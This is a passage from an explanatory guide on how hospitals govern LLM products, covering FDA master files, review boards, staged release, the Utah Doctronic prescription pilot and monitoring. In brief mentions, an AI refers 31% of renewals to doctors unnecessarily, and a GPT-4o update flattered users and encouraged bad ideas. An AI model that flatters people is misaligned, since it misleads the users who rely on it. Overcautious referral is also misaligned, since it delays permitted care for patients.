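The FDA's tentative answer is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, such as the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to give notice of updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application if the supplier agreed. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to drug approval, where a gel capsule maker tells the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company. Several device makers could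 rely on one file, which would save repeated work.

The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The main objection is that suppliers have little reason to take part. In a question quoted by Innolitics, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large supplier's business. A detailed file costs money to prepare and update, and a promise to give notice of changes would limit how fast the supplier could improve a model that millions of other customers use. Device makers may keep buying the model anyway if it is the best available.

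Innolitics is more hopeful, and thinks openness could help a supplier stand out by making FDA review easier for its customers. This could work for a supplier that wants hospital business badly enough. But Innolitics also reports that in 2024 the FDA suggested using its existing master file programme for a foundation model, so suppliers probably aren't holding back for lack of a suitable way to file.

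A master file would also do little for the group's own reviewers, because the FDA could read it but the clinical safety officer could not. A bank or law firm that used the same model could not read it either. A contract is more useful for them. The group could ask for 90 days' notice of any change to the model, the right to stay on the tested version during that time, and prompt reports of failures that other health customers have found.

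### A claimed error rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data.

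The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must tell customers about known harmful uses of its products, and either explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor check the figure. No court decided what the true error rate was, so the case doesn't show that the summaries were dangerous.

Showing that severe hallucinations are very rare takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, a company that wanted 95% confidence in a rate below one in 100,000 would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 people working full time for a year. An LLM grader could read them faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of sound summaries, people would still have to examine about 3,000 false alarms.

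The figure also depends on what the company counts. The major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues counted in clinical notes come to about 0.65% of sentences, or 19 for every 100 notes. A vendor could truthfully report either number, and a hospital that read the first as a rate per note would badly underestimate how many hallucinations its doctors would have to correct. A count of "severe" errors can leave out even more, since a company may count an error as severe only if it harmed someone and the harm was reported.

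The hospital group should therefore record that the product missed one of 473 urgent cases written by clinicians, which version was tested and in which month, and that the true miss rate could be as high as 1%. It should never write "miss rate: 0.2%" on its own. A sales team will prefer that shorter version, so the safety officer should approve the brochure as well as the safety file.

### The pull towards good news

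Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to show that a product is safe will look for reasons to think so and stop when it has enough. She has also pointed out that little research exists on whether safety cases make systems safer.

Her critics can point out that people fill in checklists with the same bias, and that there is no agreed checklist for a product like the discharge assistant. The NHS focus groups concluded that no existing standard could replace DCB0129 and DCB0160. Their preference for updating these two standards is not surprising, because the groups included makers and safety officers who already work with them.

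In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They had left over 40% of the hazards open, and the work had become largely a paperwork exercise.

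The hospital group could make the same mistake if its safety case cited "No patient came to harm" as strong evidence from its supervised study of 200 patients. The study would include only about four urgent cases, so an assistant that missed one urgent case in ten would probably have the same result.

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to call the document a "risk case" and make it much shorter. A new name would do little by itself, but a shorter document would help, because a medical director can find a doubtful step more easily in ten pages than in 400. The group can also write next to each claim what evidence would disprove it and whether anyone has looked for that evidence. For sepsis, they could search emergency department records for patients whom the assistant had reassured during the supervised study.

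The strongest remedy is probably to pay someone to try to show that the assistant is unsafe. The group could give a sepsis nurse from another hospital the full file, including every failed test, and a week with the assistant. Her fee would not depend on whether the assistant launches. The group should attach her unedited report and its own replies to the safety case, so that the medical director reads her objections before signing.

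## How an internal review board decides

The hospital group's medical director now has the safety case for the discharge assistant and an outside nurse's objections to it. In many hospitals she would take both to an AI governance board, a committee that decides whether the hospital may use an AI product, for which patients and on what conditions. On the evidence so far, the board should release the assistant in English but not yet let it answer in Spanish without a nurse, because the group has tested too few Spanish cases.

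### Governance boards and research ethics boards

American hospitals that do research also have an institutional review board (IRB), which protects the people who take part in studies. The IRB checks that the risks to them are as small as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits. It also checks that researchers choose participants fairly and obtain their informed consent.

An IRB is the wrong body to decide on a launch because, under federal research rules, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Magnus, in *AI Governance at Stanford*, concludes that the later effects of an AI system are outside an IRB's remit. An IRB could therefore approve the group's supervised study of 200 patients without asking who will answer the alerts from 20,000 conversations a month. The governance board has to ask that question, but it is badly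 placed to protect the 200 patients because it acts for a hospital that wants the product to work.

A pilot needs review by both the internal review board and the institutional review board (IRB) if it is research and also brings a new product into the hospital's care. The federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A pilot that only checks whether the group's own nurses can keep up with the alerts may count as quality improvement, which often needs no IRB approval. However, the assistant is probably a medical device, and the FDA's separate rules generally require IRB review for studies that test a device on patients, so the supervised study should go to both boards. The project team should not classify the pilot itself, because it has an incentive to call it "quality improvement", which could save months.

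Ethics review and the decision to deploy can be separate. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital where the ethics committee classed an LLM tool for patient records as a "practice study", which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership authorised the deployment. Doctors could ignore the tool, and it did not change who made clinical decisions. The case for treating the discharge assistant the same way is weaker, because its replies reach patients before any clinician sees them.

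### The American guidance and what followed

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and clinical group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance recommends that hospitals have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and report regularly to their governing board. The structure can be part of an existing committee. The guidance also recommends that hospitals find out whether a tool has been tested on the populations they serve, which is the difficulty with the assistant's Spanish.

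The guidance contains no pass marks. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks with more practical detail, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The program does not certify individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Certification is therefore some evidence that a hospital has a sound process, but the hospital can still approve a bad chatbot.

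The Joint Commission considered prescribing who sits on the board but decided against it. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that in some small hospitals "the chief operating officer is the same person who's fixing the boiler". That is a good reason not to require seven specialists, but each hospital still has to decide who can refuse a product.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect courts to consider it when judging whether a hospital took reasonable care. A doctor sued by a patient could also cite it to argue that checking the AI was the hospital's job. Courts may make allowances for a hospital with little money, but the hospital would be unwise to count on that.

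### From the intake form to the expiry date

The process starts with an intake form. Whoever requests the product writes down what it will do, who will use it, what data it needs, who supplies it and who will own it after launch. The owner should be a named person. For the discharge assistant, the form should also state plainly that the worst thing the assistant could do is reassure a patient who then dies.

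The board's staff then assign a risk tier, which determines how much evidence the product needs. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) suggests rating a product low, medium or high on 11 questions about patient safety, such as how closely it interacts with patients, what happens if it fails and how much time people have to correct a wrong output. The discharge assistant rates as high risk on patient interaction because it deals with patients directly, and on human review because nobody reads the conversations it does not escalate.

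A high rating for the consequences of failure should be enough to put a product in the top tier. A board should not average these ratings, because a product could be rated low on most of the 11 questions and still be able to kill someone.

*Large language models in healthcare*, a research review, proposes sorting LLM uses into three tiers: administrative drafting, drafts that need a clinician's sign-off, and systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. Systems in the top tier would need robustness tests and separate results for different groups of patients. These requirements are reasonable, but 89% of the studies in the review used benchmarks or simulations, so nobody has yet shown in real care that the tiers prevent harm.

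For a top-tier product, the team submits an evidence pack containing the safety case, its test results and the hazard log. Someone independent of the team then challenges that evidence. The outside nurse has already done much of this for the assistant, and the board should put her objections to the team in person. Members need the papers at least a week before the meeting because it is hard to find a weak step in an argument while its author is presenting it.

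The board can approve the product, approve it with conditions, defer it or refuse it. Conditions should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "two nurses on duty for alerts from 6 to 9 p.m. every day" rather than "adequate staffing". A person outside the project team should confirm before launch that each condition holds.

The record should identify the version approved, the evidence the board saw, the conditions, and the reasons of anyone who disagreed. It should also give an expiry date rather than just a review date, because people can postpone a review indefinitely, but someone has to make a decision when an approval expires.

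### Who sits on the board and who can refuse

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* combines recommendations from several published frameworks. The committee it describes would include data scientists, developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients. For the discharge assistant, the committee also needs the manager who runs the nurses' rota, someone responsible for security and privacy, and a former patient who speaks Spanish. The developers should answer questions and leave before the vote.

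If every member of the review board can veto a product, the board will approve very little, and people will start to avoid it. Two vetoes are probably enough. The medical director should have one because she accepts the remaining risk to patients. The group's lawyer or privacy officer should have the other, for anything unlawful. The nursing manager does not need a veto if the launch depends on her written confirmation that she has the staff. If the chief executive wants to overrule a veto, he should have to explain why in writing to the hospital's governing board.

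Some products do not need approval from a full board. The University of California AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* lets a campus delegate approval of a less consequential system to the head of the unit that will use it, if the system does not use the university's institutional information. The university should document the approval as part of the purchase, whoever gives it.

Banks commonly divide the work among three "lines of defence": the staff who use a model, the risk managers who challenge it, and the internal auditors who check that the process works. For a bank's customer assistant, the head of customer service would submit the form and the risk managers would hold the veto. The auditors would take no part in the decision so that they could criticise it later.

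A small law firm can run the review with three people. The partner who wants the claims tool fills in the form, another lawyer checks 50 of the tool's drafts against the clients' documents, and a third person decides whether to approve it. In England, the third person could be the compliance officer every regulated firm must already have. If the compliance officer is the partner who wants the tool, the firm should ask an outside lawyer to decide.

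### How Stanford approved ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, has published an unusually full account of its decision to release ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask an LLM questions about a patient's medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. The team presented the results to executives in August and received permission to release ChatEHR across the organisation. On 9 September it became available to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians, who were asked to watch a training video first.

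The team had checked 447 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in July. On average, each contained about 2.5 claims that the patient's record did not support. About 0.7 of these were invented and 1.8 contradicted the record, for example by giving a wrong laboratory value. Only 44% of the summaries had at most one such claim.

Those figures would be unacceptable in a product for patients. Stanford's users can check a summary against the record, and the video stressed that they must, so the approval depends on busy doctors doing it. The average after launch was 2.3 unsupported claims, almost the same as before, so the pilot did at least give the executives an accurate picture.

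A board should ask for results on each task because they can differ widely. In earlier pilots, two-thirds of an LLM's summaries for doctors in an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of its summaries for nurses at the end of a shift were.

Stanford first decides how much review a product needs. The fullest review, a FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable Models) assessment, includes an ethics review, a business case, an analysis of the extra workload and a plan for monitoring, according to a lecture from Stanford Health Care. For the discharge assistant, the workload analysis would have shown that nurses could receive 2,356 cases a month.

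Accounts differ on which products get this assessment. Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* tells patients that the governance group applies it to every new AI tool. But in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Stanford's Nigam Shah says that a tool for transcribing online meetings, for example, would not need it. Exempting such a tool is sensible, but Stanford should tell patients that some tools are exempt.

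A group that includes executives makes the final decision. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that the executives sit on the committees themselves rather than delegating the work. This helps because executives can fund whatever a condition requires. But Stanford built ChatEHR and expects its LLM work to save about $6 million in the first year, so the people judging ChatEHR also had reasons to want it. Adding an outside reviewer would help.

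### How many hospitals test for themselves

Few hospitals have a staff like Stanford's. Paige Nong and colleagues studied American hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

The federal government's figures for 2024 look much better, probably largely because they include hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The share that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. That is progress, but more than four in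 ten hospitals still did not report checking most of their models for bias.

Even these figures may overstate how much checking hospitals do. About half of hospitals answered the survey, typically through their chief information officer, who may not want to admit that nobody had checked. The questions were also about predictive AI. In the same year, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. LLMs are usually harder to test locally than predictive models, because somebody has to read what they write.

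In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. Patients at poorer hospitals are thus less likely to encounter these tools, but when they do, the hospital is less likely to have tested them.

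Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat this work. Hospitals rely on state licensing to establish that a doctor is competent, and one authoritative body could do much the same for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private testing laboratories. The Trump administration opposes the proposal, and critics fear that a group with so many industry members would entrench the largest vendors. A shared test would still help small hospitals if an independent body ran it, but it would not show whether a hospital's own nurses would respond to the alerts.

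Responsibility can remain unclear even when a hospital has a committee. Two-thirds of the hospitals in the federal survey had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and three-quarters held more than one body accountable for evaluating it. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes than one, but each may assume that another has read the test results.

### How boards fail

A board can rely too much on the vendor's tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a widely used sepsis algorithm that performed poorly at its standard alert settings. University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of record software, had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A hospital with no data scientists can still test a product by running it on 100 of last year's cases, with the outcomes hidden, and comparing its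 answers with what happened. That is too few cases to confirm a 1% miss rate, but enough to expose a product that misses two-thirds of cases.

Another common failure is reviewing the product too late. If the hospital has already signed a three-year contract for $600,000, the board can't reject the product without wasting the money. CHAI recommends making the risk review part of procurement, and the guidance from September 2025 advises hospitals to ask vendors at that stage whether they will test the product on a representative local sample. If the hospital can't wait for the review before signing, it should at least make the contract conditional on the board's approval.

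An inaccurate description on the form can put a product in the wrong risk tier. On CHAI's scale for closeness to patients, a "non-clinical informational" chatbot is a medium risk. A manager in a hurry could describe the discharge assistant that way, since most of its conversations are about dressings and driving. Someone other than the applicant should therefore try the product before assigning the tier. A reviewer who typed in symptoms for ten minutes would see that the assistant does more than provide information.

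Strict review can also make hospitals less safe if it is slow. Suppose 60 products are waiting and the board reviews four a month. The last applicant will wait 15 months, and long before then some doctors will be pasting patients' records into a chatbot on their own phones. The board won't know about these uses, so it can't set conditions for them.

Stanford dealt with this early by giving staff an alternative. After ChatGPT came out, the hospital built SecureGPT, a chat tool staff could safely use with patient data, and studied how they used it. ChatEHR grew out of that work. Boards can also reserve full meetings for the highest-risk tier and promise a decision on low-risk products within, say, ten working days. Faster review makes it more tempting to mislabel a product as low-risk, so the board should check a few low-risk approvals each month.

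### The decision on English and Spanish

The discharge assistant missed one of 473 urgent cases in English, which is just good enough to pass. It missed none of 60 urgent cases in Spanish, but that shows only that its miss rate is below about 4.9%, not below the 1% limit. An assistant that missed 2% of urgent Spanish cases would still miss none of 60 about 30% of the time.

The same model handles both languages and modern LLMs write excellent Spanish, so good results in English suggest good results in Spanish. But the hospital's filter also contains fixed phrases that English-speaking surgeons chose, and these could miss regional words. In parts of the Caribbean, for example, people call the calf "batata", which also means sweet potato. The board needs evidence that a patient who writes that her batata is swollen will reach a nurse.

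Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 monthly conversations are in Spanish, including 40 of the 400 urgent ones. Suppose also that the nurses' telephone line misses 3% of urgent cases in either language, and that a nurse who reviews the assistant's Spanish replies catches 90% of the urgent cases the assistant missed. The table compares four decisions under these assumptions.

| Decision | English-speaking patients missed a month | Spanish-speaking patients missed a month | Main drawback |
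|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the release | 10.8 | 1.2 | Everyone stays on a telephone line that misses more emergencies |
| Release in English only | Up to 3.6 | 1.2 | Spanish speakers get a slower and possibly less safe service |
| Release in English, with a nurse reviewing every Spanish conversation | Up to 3.6 | Up to 0.2 | About 333 hours of bilingual nursing a month |
| Wait until the assistant passes in both languages | 10.8 until then, up to 3.6 afterwards | 1.2 until then, up to 0.4 afterwards | Delay for everyone |

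Refusal is the worst choice for patients if the estimate for the telephone line is right. Refusal would make sense only if the assistant had failed in English or the group had too few nurses to answer the assistant's alerts.

An English-only release is inexpensive and stays within the evidence, but it disadvantages people who often already have worse access to care. An English speaker with a question at 3 a.m. would get an answer in seconds, while a Spanish speaker might wait 20 minutes for an interpreter or give up. The telephone line may also miss more than 3% of emergencies when an interpreter is involved. Some patients would use the assistant anyway in limited English, which the group may not have tested either. American hospitals that take federal money must give patients with limited English meaningful access to their services, so the group's lawyer would need to agree that the telephone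 line meets this requirement.

Delaying the launch until both languages have been tested treats everyone equally and puts pressure on managers to finish the Spanish test. But each month of delay could mean about seven more missed emergencies among English speakers, and no Spanish speaker would be safer in the meantime. The board should look for a way to keep pressure on managers without those additional missed emergencies.

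Nurse review protects Spanish speakers best, as long as the nurse reads each reply carefully before it goes out. Reviewing 2,000 conversations a month at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours. Covering the service around the clock would take about 730 hours, because a nurse must be on duty even when nobody is writing. The group could limit the service to 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and send patients who write in Spanish at night to the telephone line. If three-quarters of the conversations came during the day, reviewing them would take 250 hours a month, or $12,500 at $50 an hour.

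More testing could end that expense. If the assistant has not changed since the first 60 Spanish cases, the group can count them towards a larger test, but it must set the total before running any more. It could run another 239 cases (299 in total) with no misses allowed, which would cost about $12,000 at $50 a participant. Or it could run another 413 (473 in total) with one miss allowed, which would cost about $21,000. If the assistant's true miss rate in Spanish is 0.1%, its chance of passing from here is 79% on the smaller test and 94% on the larger one. The larger test is worth the extra $9,000 because failing could mean many more months of nurse review.

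The board should therefore approve the English release for six months, while a nurse reviews Spanish conversations during the day and the larger Spanish test is under way. Patients who write in Spanish should be told that a nurse reads their messages. If the assistant fails the test, the nurse review continues. If the group has not finished the test after six months, the English approval expires as well, which gives managers who want to keep the assistant a good reason to pay for the test.

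## Staged release, model changes and withdrawal

The board can approve the discharge assistant without giving it to every patient at once. In a staged release, each step is another launch gate: the product reaches more people, or works with less supervision, only after it meets conditions the organisation set in writing beforehand. The hospital group also needs rules for testing changes and for switching the assistant off, because its supplier, its leaflets and its patients will all change after the board's vote.

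### Four stages for the discharge assistant

| Stage | Who uses it | Who checks it | What opens the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Ward staff playing patients | The project team | The assistant passes the tests with prepared cases |
| Small supervised group | 200 patients | A nurse watches every conversation | At most one miss in 473 acted urgent cases, and every alert from the staff trial reached a nurse |
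| Wider use | Patients of one hospital for a month, then all four | A clinician reads every unescalated conversation by the next day | The real patients' messages resemble the acted ones, and the nurses' rota is full |
| Less supervision | Patients of all four hospitals | Clinicians read samples, and every conversation that an emergency visit followed | At most one miss in 473 real urgent cases |

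The staff trial mostly exposes practical faults, such as alerts that don't reach a nurse's phone. It is a poor test for missed emergencies, because nurses know which symptoms to mention.

Managers will be most tempted to skip the daily reading in the third stage, which is expensive. About 2% of conversations are urgent, so the group needs roughly 23,650 conversations to see 473 urgent cases. Some 20,900 of those would never reach a nurse. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 1,040 hours and cost $52,000 at $50 an hour. (These figures include the Spanish conversations, some of which a nurse reads anyway.)

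The cost is the same whether the group collects the cases at one hospital over nearly five months or at all four in five weeks. A slow release limits the damage if the assistant is worse than the tests suggested, but it leaves more patients on a telephone line that misses 3% of emergencies. A month at one hospital is a reasonable compromise. It would include about 100 urgent cases, and an assistant with a 5% miss rate would almost certainly miss at least one. If the assistant then narrowly fails the last gate, the clinicians keep reading cases.

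Other fields can use the same stages. Garfield.Law began with a lawyer reading every document, and a bank could first run its assistant on its own employees' accounts.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, the AI service Doctronic has offered Utah residents renewals of certain prescriptions for $4 each. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months.

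The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Doctors check prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts give different quotas. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) apply the 250 to each class of medicine. The contract lists at least nine classes, so the first phase could involve 250 checks in total or more than 2,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the differences. Patients should still be able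 to find out which version applies to them.

The contract also sets no results that the company must reach before the next phase, though it lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. Utah did better with a later pilot by Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

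Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%, which raised the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, which is generous because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

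However, requiring 98% agreement with doctors may be too strict for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an update for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. If two doctors agree only 91% of the time, even a perfect AI would struggle to reach 98%. A limit on harmful disagreements would be a better pass mark. The state asked the company to rate the risk of each disagreement, and in the first three months it rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

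The AI was also cautious, and doctors considered 31% of its referrals to them unnecessary. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state welcomed this caution in a new system and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the doctors' earlier reviews will apply to a version that no longer exists, so the count of 250 should start again.

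The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That review did keep the immediate risk low. But Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. Such a group is poorly placed to judge when doctors can stop checking refills. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

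Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. State data that journalists obtained in October show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The published figures don't include outcomes for the rest. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as running on 1 December, and the state does not appear to have announced a second phase. The original 12 months ran from the signing in October 2025, so the state has presumably extended the contract or is counting the 12 months from the January launch.

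Utah now seems to want clearer conditions for moving from one phase to the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish the date of each phase change, the results that triggered it, and the rate at which doctors disagree with one another. A draft law of 24 November goes further by defining "meaningful review". A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By that definition, only Doctronic's first phase includes meaningful review, and the discharge assistant would have it only for the first 200 patients. Under the draft, systems that act without such review could operate in Utah only under an agreement like Doctronic's.

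### What monitoring can find

Once the clinicians stop reading everything, many hospitals would have them read a random sample, but rare errors seldom turn up in one. If the assistant just meets its limit, it misses 4 urgent cases a month among about 17,600 conversations that it did not escalate. A random review of 500 would find, on average:

500 × 4 ÷ 17,600 = about 0.1 missed cases

Reviewers would take most of a year to find one missed urgent patient. If the assistant became ten times worse and missed 40 urgent patients a month, reviewers would find about one a month on average, and none in about a third of months. Clinicians would have to spend 465 hours reading about 9,300 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 4 patients missed each month at the original rate. Doctronic's third phase has the same weakness. If 4 of 2,000 monthly renewals were dangerous, doctors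 who checked 5% of renewals would find one dangerous renewal every five months on average.

Counting alerts takes less work but is not much better at revealing missed emergencies. At the two limits, the assistant sends about 11.8% of conversations to a nurse, and chance would move the weekly figure by about one percentage point either way. If the assistant began to miss half of all emergencies and nothing else changed, the figure would fall to 10.8%, which the manager could easily mistake for an ordinary quiet week.

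The group therefore has to look at what happened to the patients. It should match every conversation against emergency visits, readmissions and deaths in the next few days, and against complaints. Suppose 250 unescalated conversations a month are followed by an emergency visit within three days, and three-quarters of the missed patients come to one of the group's own hospitals. Clinicians who read those 250 conversations would find about 3 of the 4 missed cases while reading half as many conversations as in the random sample. Most of the 250 visits would be unrelated to the assistant, so a clinician has to judge for each one whether the patient had mentioned a warning sign or the assistant should have asked about one.

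Linked records leave out patients who went to another hospital. The group could phone 100 randomly chosen patients a month to estimate how many went elsewhere, and ask neighbouring hospitals for their records if the number is large.

A bank can match its assistant's chats with complaints and refunded charges, and the maker of the claims tool can match the tool's drafts with claims the court rejected.

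### Which changes need a new test

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier offers a newer model | Everything, with fresh prepared and acted cases |
| Instructions | "Keep replies under 80 words" | All the prepared cases |
| Documents | A new leaflet on hip surgery | Questions that the leaflet answers, and urgent cases after hip surgery |
| Users | Parents of children who have had their tonsils out | New cases from these families, then a small supervised group |
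| Intended use | Advising patients on doses | Everything, starting with the list of hazards and the question of which laws apply |

An instruction to keep replies short could stop the assistant from asking the follow-up question that reveals a clot. Some safety fixes need less testing. A fixed rule that sends one more phrase to a nurse, and does nothing else, can't cause a new miss, so the group only has to check that it doesn't give the nurses too many false alarms.

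Small changes also add up. Suppose the assistant launches with a miss rate of 0.5% and ten changes each add 0.1 percentage points. No affordable test would detect any one of them, yet the final version would miss 1.5% of urgent cases. That version would fail a full test against the original pass mark more than 99% of the time. The group should therefore run a full test before each six-month approval expires, even if every change looked trivial. It should also release minor changes together, since another acted test costs about $24,000.

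Intended use tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use of AI in health care soon leads to many more. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that in October Utah approved three further pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Each pilot may be sensible, but good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence for any of them.

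### UpDoc's change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a cleared device needs a new application to make a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must review and document other changes itself. A change control plan lets the maker get the FDA's agreement to some changes in advance. The maker must submit the plan with its original application, so Crowell & Moring advises makers to start the plan while designing the product.

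When the FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app, it also approved such a plan. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the blood sugar target
- references to insulin products
- new dosing features, such as adjusting for a meal
- the design and language of the screens
- new ways of entering data, such as from another app

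Every changed version must pass every automated test. Data from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have typed, with no unit conversion errors. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same readings always produce the same dose.

These conditions are strong for the calculator but weak for the conversation. Fixed code that passes every test today will pass the same tests tomorrow, but an LLM that correctly records 50 out of 50 spoken readings could still get almost 6% of readings wrong. The plan lets UpDoc add Spanish and Mandarin as interface improvements, with usability testing in proportion to the risk. The hospital's board was right to treat Spanish as a much larger step, although a patient reading out a number can be misunderstood in fewer ways than one describing a swollen leg.

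None of the five categories covers replacing the language model. If its supplier retired the model, UpDoc would have to decide whether a new one could significantly affect safety and, if so, get a new clearance before switching. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that change control plans may become central to how the agency oversees LLM devices after launch. A useful plan for the discharge assistant would name the tests a new model must pass, the pass marks, and the number of fresh cases. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept a plan that broad.

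### When the supplier changes the model

The group's main protection is version pinning, which means telling the supplier's system to use one dated version of the model instead of whichever is newest. Large suppliers generally offer this. Pinning prevents most unexpected changes, but the supplier may still change the filters around the model and will eventually withdraw the old version.

A notice clause determines how long the group has to prepare. With 90 days, it could spend the first month on prepared and role-played tests, the second on a small supervised group, and the third on daily review at one hospital. With 30 days, it would probably have to choose between an untested model and no assistant. The group can shorten the work by testing new models as they are released, before it has to switch. It could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no supplier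 could retire it, but would then have to maintain and secure it.

Repeated tests help detect unannounced changes. The group could run the same 200 prepared cases every night. The results will vary slightly, but a sudden shift when the group changed nothing suggests that the supplier changed something. Cases that the assistant gets right only some of the time are the most sensitive, because a small change in the model will affect their results first.

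Suppliers' own checks are not enough. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it first had liked it. A staged release fails in this way when the decision to expand it depends on whether users like the answers. Patients using the discharge assistant, for example, might prefer a version that worries them less, even if it were less safe.

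### Reporting incidents

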